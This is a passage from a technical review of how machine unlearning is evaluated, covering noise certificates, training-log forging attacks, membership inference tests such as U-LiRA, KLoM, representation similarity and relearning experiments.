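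Noise this large should reduce accuracy considerably. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MNIST digit treated as a vector has a length of about 9, so a $\sigma$ of 0.79 would typically shift each class score by about 7. At 20% deletion the measured distance was 0.15, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.57 and a shift of about 5. Yet Qiao and colleagues report that the unlearned model lost only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy at that deletion level. They trained it with a strong penalty on large weights, so its class scores were probably small even before any noise was added, and it is hard to see how the reported accuracy could have been measured with that much noise.

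Their guarantees are much weaker for larger models. They set $\varepsilon$ to 100 for the convolutional network, which allows one probability to be more than $10^{43}$ times another. For ResNet-18, they simply add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the measured CIFAR-10 distance of 0.06 were a proven bound, this noise would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 36 at $\delta = 0.001$.

These calculations all use a measured distance for $\Delta$, which is not enough for a guarantee. If the next deletion leaves a distance of 0.42, the formula gives a $\sigma$ of 1.59, and a developer who had chosen 0.79 would have promised a stronger guarantee than the noise supports. Qiao and colleagues' noise formula uses the actual error, but calculating that error for a real request would require the retrained model. A valid certificate needs an upper bound on the distance that holds for every deletion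 it covers, with numerical values for the bound's constants.

### Why zero distance proves nothing to an outsider

A regulator, or the person who asked for deletion, has to trust the developer about which data went into each of the two training runs. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even identical weights could not prove the forgotten example was left out, because training may reach the same weights with or without it.

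Their argument concerns a training log, which records the weights and the batch at each step. A verifier checks the log by recomputing each step and testing whether the result matches the recorded weights to within a small tolerance $\tau$, which allows for rounding noise. A dishonest developer can take the original model's log, find every batch that contains the forgotten example, and swap in another batch that gives almost the same gradient. The weights stay the same, but the log now describes a training run on the retain set. By that log, the original model counts as a retrained model, so its distance to the reference is zero.

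Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It is possible because SGD averages gradients over a batch, so large batches from the same source tend to give similar updates. If $v$ is the variance of a single example's update, summed over all the weights, then for a batch of size $b$

$$\Pr\big[\lVert\text{update} - \text{average update}\rVert_2 \ge \tau\big] \le \frac{v}{b\,\tau^2}$$

With $v = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and batches of 10,000, this probability is at most 1%, so two batches are within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. Forging a whole log is harder because every replaced step must pass. By this argument, guaranteeing about a 99% chance over 1,000 steps would require batches of roughly 10 million. The theorem holds for any tolerance above zero, but it assumes the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting new data indefinitely.

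Thudi and colleagues also tried forging in practice, on a small image network trained on MNIST. They drew random batches that left out the forgotten example and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded step. With batches of 1,000, the error was about $10^{-6}$. When they drew from only 1,000 of the images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. Each update multiplies the gradient by a learning rate of 0.01, so an error of $10^{-6}$ in the weights means the gradients differed by about $10^{-4}$.

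They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a developer can prove at most that they ran a particular one. They also say that forging invalidates approximate unlearning, which seems too strong. A forged log uses batches that someone selected to imitate the forgotten example's effect, while honest retraining draws its batches without looking at that example. Forging shows that a retraining run could have produced the weights, but definitions based on equal distributions already require more than that. Forging also doesn't change what the distance to a real retrained model means for an honest developer comparing two methods.

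### How hard forging is

Forging works only if its errors are small enough to be mistaken for rounding noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured that noise by recomputing training steps for several types of network on tables, images and text. Repeated runs differ mainly because software picks the fastest routine for the hardware, and different routines add numbers in different orders. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so a verifier who sets the tolerance no higher than the noise would catch them.

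An earlier reply by Baluta and colleagues was stricter. Suliman and colleagues summarise it as arguing that a verifier should accept no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic, and as proving that the existing attacks can't achieve zero error. They think this standard is workable when the original hardware and software are available, but unrealistic otherwise.

Exact forging is trivial if the retain set contains an identical copy of the forgotten example, because the copy can replace it without changing the gradient. Without a duplicate it is much harder. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues write the problem as a system of linear equations in which every solution is a batch with the same gradient. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but a usable one must consist of real images, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a single label each. Suliman and colleagues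 conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. Nobody has proved this, and a better approximate attack would only need to bring its error below the rounding noise.

Other work tries to make the training process checkable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) builds on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. It adds defences against two known approximate attacks. One searches random batches, and the other replaces each forgotten example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. The framework also accounts for forged batches of a different size from the original, since a dishonest developer only needs the update to match.

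Thudi and colleagues had pointed out that verifiable computation is not enough, because a developer could first find a forged batch and then truthfully prove that it trained on that batch. A verifier would also need some control over where the batches came from. All these checks depend on records of the training run. An outsider who receives only two sets of final weights has no steps to recompute, and a distance of zero between them could mean that the developer sent the same file twice.

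## What outputs, internal representations and relearning add

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of reordered hidden units, but outputs still vary between random seeds, so a difference between one unlearned model and one retrained model could easily be noise. The strongest output tests therefore use many models of each kind and measure, for each example, how well an observer could tell the two sets of outputs apart.

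### Per-example ε in the NeurIPS competition

The 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition scored its entries this way. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe the scoring, and a larger evaluation they ran afterwards, in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* The original model was a ResNet-18 that predicted age group from photographs of faces. The forget set contained every photograph of certain people, about 2% of the training data.

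For one forgotten photograph, the procedure is:

1. Train $N$ retrained models with different seeds, and produce $N$ unlearned models.
2. Give the photograph to all of them and record the probability $p$ that each assigns to the correct age group, rescaled to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The rescaling brings the values closer to a bell curve.
3. Try many simple rules for guessing from this number whether a model is unlearned or retrained. Some rules use one threshold, and others pick out the values between two thresholds.
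4. Convert each rule's error rates into a value of $\varepsilon$ and keep the largest.

The conversion follows from the definition of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning. Let $a$ be the share of unlearned models that a rule wrongly calls retrained, and $b$ the share of retrained models that it wrongly calls unlearned. The rule says "retrained" for a share $1-b$ of the retrained models and a share $a$ of the unlearned ones. The definition requires $1-b \le e^{\varepsilon}a + \delta$, and the same argument with the roles swapped gives a second condition, so

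$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b}\right\}$$

Suppose $a$ is 10%, $b$ is 30% and $\delta$ is close to zero. The two terms are $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.95. A rule that does no better than a coin toss gives a lower bound of zero.

Each photograph gets points that halve with every 0.5 increase in $\varepsilon$, and the forgetting score is the average over the forget set. The final score is the forgetting score multiplied by the unlearned models' retain and test accuracies, each divided by the retrained models' corresponding accuracy.

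With exact error rates, the largest $\varepsilon$ would be a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$, since another rule might separate the models better. With a finite sample, it can also be too high, because the evaluation chooses the best rule and scores it on the same models. The sample size also limits how large a finite $\varepsilon$ can be. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest nonzero error rate is 1/512, so the limit is about $\ln 512 \approx 6.2$. When a rule makes no errors, the evaluation sets $\varepsilon$ to infinity.

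All this takes a great deal of training:

| Evaluation | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 20 repeats, reusing trained models | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 20 repeats, new models every time | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |

Reusing the trained models gave the same ranking as training new ones, and similar scores. The competition's version, which used one original model, underrated a leading entry that adds no random noise. That entry's unlearned models were probably too similar to one another to cover the range of retrained models.

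The entry that pruned 99% of the weights had the best forgetting score, but it also lost the most when the final score took accuracy into account.

Accuracy gaps did not reliably predict the forgetting score. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, with 93.6% forget accuracy against 85.6% for retraining, but several other methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. Several competition entries beat the published methods, possibly partly because entrants could tune their entries using scores from a public leaderboard.

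### A membership test for each example

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) uses many models to show that the usual membership inference tests are too weak. Most apply one rule to every example. But a model can be unsure about a hard image it trained on and confident about an easy one it didn't train on, so the result of a single rule depends on difficulty as well as membership.

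Their test, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each example. It fits one bell curve to the outputs of models that trained on the example and then unlearned it, and another to the outputs of models that never trained on it. If a new model gives the output $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the example is

$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}$$

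where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve, and $f$ and $n$ stand for "forgotten" and "never seen". Suppose the curves are centred on 2 and 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An output of 2.5 then gives a probability of 73%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They took 40 random forget sets for each model, each with 200 images from the same class, and unlearned each set separately, producing 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these to fit the curves and half to test the attack.

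Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack both guessed correctly more than 78% of the time. The strongest methods brought the single-rule attack below 55%. One of them was SCRUB, which trains a model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. Against these methods, U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times the single-rule attack's. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that takes little compute may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it makes all of them look safer than they are.

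The averages also hide bad results for individual examples. With every method, some forgotten images became easier to identify after unlearning. Many retained images, which most evaluations do not check, also became easier to identify. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, increased the estimated risk for nearly 70% of retained images.

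Hayes and colleagues ran a smaller test on Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 invented examples (random strings, private facts and false answers), then tried to unlearn one type of invented example at a time. When they unlearned by fine-tuning on the retain set, U-LiRA's accuracy fell below 80% only for the random strings. Its accuracy on those was lowest after two passes, but by the tenth it was as high as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute such reversals to a loss so high that the attack can identify the example by it. The results came from only ten models of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

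Even a good test can give the wrong result for a single model. For one CIFAR-10 image, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 models that had trained on the image and then unlearned it. The models differed only in batch order, and U-LiRA wrongly classified ten of them as never having trained on the image.

### KLoM

U-LiRA can fail to detect that unlearning has ruined a model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical method whose models produce the same output for every image. U-LiRA would label every image "forgotten", which is right for all the forgotten images and wrong for all the unseen ones. Its accuracy would be 50%, the score for perfect unlearning. In practice, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate scored nearly 50% on U-LiRA, while the model's accuracy on unseen images fell by about 20%.

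Their alternative, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), compares unlearned models directly with retrained ones. A margin measures how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For each input $x$, KLoM sorts the margins of the two groups of models into bins and calculates

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b r_b \ln\frac{r_b}{u_b}$$

where $r_b$ and $u_b$ are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin $b$. Suppose half the retrained models fall in each of two bins, while the unlearned models split 80% and 20%. The score is

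$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

The score is zero when the shares are identical. To avoid dividing by zero, Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a share of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12.

Georgiev and colleagues use 100 models of each kind, so sampling noise matters. A bin that contains one retrained model and no unlearned ones adds 0.07 to the score even if the two procedures are equivalent. The bins may also be too coarse. They clip the margins to between −100 and 100 and use 20 bins. If the bins are equally wide, each spans 10, and for margins measured as log-odds, confidences of 50% and 99.99% would fall in the same bin.

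KLoM needs about 100 unlearning runs per forget set, compared with 2,000 in Georgiev and colleagues' U-LiRA evaluation. It also has to be measured on more than the forget set. For one of nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, the gradient ascent settings with the best 99th-percentile score on the forgotten images produced a model with 10.92% accuracy, close to random guessing, compared with 88.46% for retraining. In their main comparisons, Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting KLoM on the forget set, the retain set and unseen images. By this measure, older methods often did worse than leaving the original model unchanged.

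The best results came from oracle matching, which fine-tunes the original model to copy a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and part of the retain set. It took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, whereas ordinary retraining needed more than 60% to match it on the forget set. Oracle matching requires the outputs of the retrained model it is meant to replace, so it isn't a practical unlearning method. Georgiev and colleagues therefore predict those outputs from models trained on random subsets of the data. This works nearly as well, but for their main results they trained 20,000 such models in advance.

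### The same outputs from different representations

A network can agree with a retrained model on every training example and still process the forgotten ones differently inside. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove this with a short construction. Let $h(x)$ be an input's representation, the list of numbers that enters the last layer, and let that layer multiply it by a matrix $W$. If $W$ sends some non-zero vector $z$ to zero, define the unlearned model's representations as

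$$h_u(x) = \begin{cases} h_r(x) + z & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set}\\ h_r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the retain set}\end{cases}$$

The outputs are identical, since $W(h_r(x)+z) = Wh_r(x) + Wz = Wh_r(x)$. But every forgotten example has a different representation.

Suppose $W$ adds up two numbers. The representations (2, 1) and (3, 0) both give an output of 3, and they differ by $z = (1, -1)$. Anyone who could read the first number could tell them apart. A ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes has 512 numbers in this layer, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on its output.

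The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training would produce one. The agreement also covers only the training data. To see what happens in practice, Yong and colleagues removed one class, aeroplanes, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the unlearned models with ten retrained ones.

One of their measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be one example's representation in the first model, and each row of $Y$ the same example's representation in the second, with the averages subtracted. Then

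$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar the first model's representations are for each pair of examples, and CKA is the cosine between this matrix and the second model's. Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its matrix, so CKA can compare models trained with different seeds.

They also trained a linear probe, a new last layer on top of the frozen network, to see how well the original labels could still be read from the representations. These are the results on the forgotten class:

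| Model | Forget accuracy | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

Pairs of retrained models had CKA values between about 0.78 and 0.84, and every unlearned model fell well below that range. This is good evidence of a real difference, because the range reflects ordinary variation between seeds.

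The probe and CKA identify different methods as closest to retraining. SCRUB almost matches retraining on the probe, but by CKA it is farther from retraining than the unedited model is. POUR-P, which edits the representations directly, has the best CKA of the four methods and the worst probe result. Neither measure establishes how much a model remembers. Even the retrained models reach 45% on the probe, above the 10% expected from guessing, because features learned from other classes help to recognise aeroplanes.

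### RULER's calibrated similarity

Khan and colleagues' activation distance had no measured value for "as close as retraining gets". Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, try to supply one by using the retained records as a comparison group. Let $s(x)$ be the cosine similarity between a record's representation in the unlearned model and in the retrained one. Their main metric is

$$M_2 = \underset{x\in D_f}{\text{mean}}\ s(x) - \underset{x\in D_r}{\text{median}}\ s(x)$$

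A value of zero means the two models agree about as well on forgotten records as on retained ones. A negative value is supposed to indicate leftover influence. To check that zero is attainable, Cosma and Finke applied the metric to 450 pairs of retrained models, and the values were centred roughly on zero.

Researchers tested four unlearning methods on ten tabular datasets, with ten seeds each and with 1%, 5% or 10% of the records deleted. On average, all four methods passed a standard membership inference test. $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and deletion size, and significantly so in ten of them. The differences were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

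Some of this effect may come from the formula, which compares a mean with a median. Suppose the forgotten and retained records both have similarities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00. The mean is 0.98 and the median is 0.99, so $M_2$ is −0.01 even though the two groups are identical. Cosma and Finke's retained records also have a tail of low similarities. When they used the mean for both groups, only three of the 12 results remained significant, and five changed sign.

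The check on retrained pairs is only partial evidence against this explanation because those pairs used different seeds, whereas the original and retrained models in the main experiment shared one. The spread of similarities could easily differ between the two cases. The metric also depends on that pairing of original and retrained models. With ordinary mini-batches instead of full-batch training, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods.

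RULER includes another metric, $M_4$, that needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record inside the unlearned model and ranks that similarity against the corresponding similarities for retained records. A rank of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the forgotten record blends in. On the tabular data, however, retrained models gave much the same ranks as unlearned ones, even on datasets where the ranks were well above 0.5. A high rank can therefore reflect the shape of the data. On a set of face photographs, the ranks before unlearning were 0.73–0.94, which Cosma and Finke interpret as memory of particular people. Calculating the ranks for a model retrained without those people would test that interpretation.

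### Relearning after an almost perfect match

Relearning tests measure how quickly a model picks up the forgotten material when it trains on some of it again. The baseline is how quickly a retrained model, which starts without the material, learns it from the same training.

In a simple model, matching a retrained model's outputs is enough to recover its weights. Georgiev and colleagues show this with a ridge regression that has 400 weights and 100 training examples, five of them to be forgotten. Both the original and the retrained weights are combinations of the training inputs, and only one such combination gives the retrained model's predictions on all 100 examples. Matching those predictions on the full training set, a method called oracle matching, therefore converges to the retrained weights. Matching them only on the retained examples made almost no progress, because less than 0.01%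 of the change from the original to the retrained weights lay in the directions of the retained inputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether oracle matching removes what a language model has learned. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean. The retrained model saw only the English. They then applied oracle matching by training two students to copy the retrained model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights.

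Both students came to match the retrained model almost exactly. When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean, the student that started from the original weights learned it much faster than the retrained model, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the retrained model's speed. The same happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

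The student with random starting weights serves as a control. Both students had the same teacher and the same target outputs, so the other student most likely relearned faster because of something left in its original weights. The match was not perfect, and small differences in outputs may have remained, but those would have to explain why only one student relearned quickly. An output test such as KLoM would probably rate both students as close to retraining.

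Lee and colleagues mainly study removing capabilities, so their forget set is a whole language or skill. Their experiment doesn't show how much a student would keep about a few deleted records.

### Recovery from the retain set alone

An unlearned model can regain accuracy on forgotten examples even when the new training data do not include them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and forget accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

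If the retain set had supplied the missing information, the retrained model would have improved too, so the unlearned model's weights must still have held it. This is a problem for methods that forget by fine-tuning on the retain set, and for the many competition entries that end with such training to repair the model's accuracy. An evaluation just after unlearning could also miss the problem, since 50% was the right result at that point.

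The best-resisting models were those whose weights had moved farthest from the original model's. This is a different L2 distance from the one to the retrained model, and it runs the other way:

| Distance | Formula | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| To the retrained model | $\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2$ | Smaller |
| From the original model | $\lVert w_u - w_o\rVert_2$ | Larger, for resisting recovery |

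The two goals can conflict. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2 \ge \lVert w_u - w_o\rVert_2 - \lVert w_r - w_o\rVert_2$$

In Qiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model's weights were probably about 0.11 from those of its paired retrained model. An edit that moved the weights by 5 would leave the unlearned model at least 4.89 from the retrained one, more than 40 times as far as the original was. Judged by its distance from the original, the retrained model would look highly vulnerable to relearning, even though it had never trained on the forget set and so had nothing to recover. Distance from the original can therefore help compare approximate edits, but it does not define forgetting.

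Lee and colleagues' own unlearning method gives some support to the idea that moving farther helps. After suppressing a capability, they damage the model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise:

$$w_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta\,N$$

where $N$ is noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. They then train the damaged model to copy the suppressed one. More damage generally makes relearning slower but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. Distance and damage increase together here, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

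Weight distance alone is not enough to predict how fast a model relearns. Reordering the original model's hidden units can move its weights a long way, but the reordered model would train exactly as the original does, apart from the order of its units, and so would relearn at the same speed. No serious unlearning method does this, and distance may still be a good predictor among methods in use. It probably predicts well when moving the weights also disrupts what they store.

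### Whether the direction of change predicts relearning

Another candidate is the direction in which unlearning moves a model's representations. Yong and colleagues average the change in representation from the original to the unlearned model, do the same for the change from the original to a retrained model, and take the cosine between the two averages. They calculate this separately for the forget set and the retain set. The forget-retain alignment gap is the first cosine minus the second:

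$$\text{gap} = \cos(\Delta_u^{f}, \Delta_r^{f}) - \cos(\Delta_u^{r}, \Delta_r^{r})$$

where the superscripts mark the forget and retain sets, and the subscripts mark the unlearned and retrained models. A large gap means that unlearning imitates retraining on the forgotten examples much better than on the retained ones.

They also gave the models a few forgotten images to train on, and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on unseen images of the forgotten class:

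| Model | Forget cosine | Retain cosine | Gap | Passes to relearn | Runs that relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.956 | 0.543 | 0.413 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 |
| Amnesiac | 0.767 | 0.278 | 0.489 | – | 0 of 3 |
| POUR-D | 0.849 | 0.064 | 0.785 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 |
| SCRUB | 0.925 | −0.280 | 1.205 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.884 | −0.336 | 1.220 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 |

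The two models with the smallest gaps were the slowest to relearn, but Selective Synaptic Dampening, which has the largest gap, relearned more slowly than SCRUB or POUR-D. Yong and colleagues do not propose the gap as a predictor of relearning, and five kinds of model are too few to show that it is one. The gap can also be small when both cosines are poor. POUR-P's gap of 0.415 is almost the same as the retrained model's, although both of its cosines are lower.

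Relearning speeds can also mislead. When SCRUB recovered the forgotten class, its accuracy on the other nine classes was 0%. It was probably labelling nearly everything an aeroplane, which requires little memory of aeroplanes. The Selective Synaptic Dampening result is more convincing because those models kept 79–83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36–58% for the retrained models that relearned.

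Amnesiac never reached the relearning threshold, although its internal representations were farther from the retrained model's than those of any other method in the earlier table (CKA 0.087). A model's representations can therefore differ greatly from a retrained model's without making the forgotten class easy to relearn.
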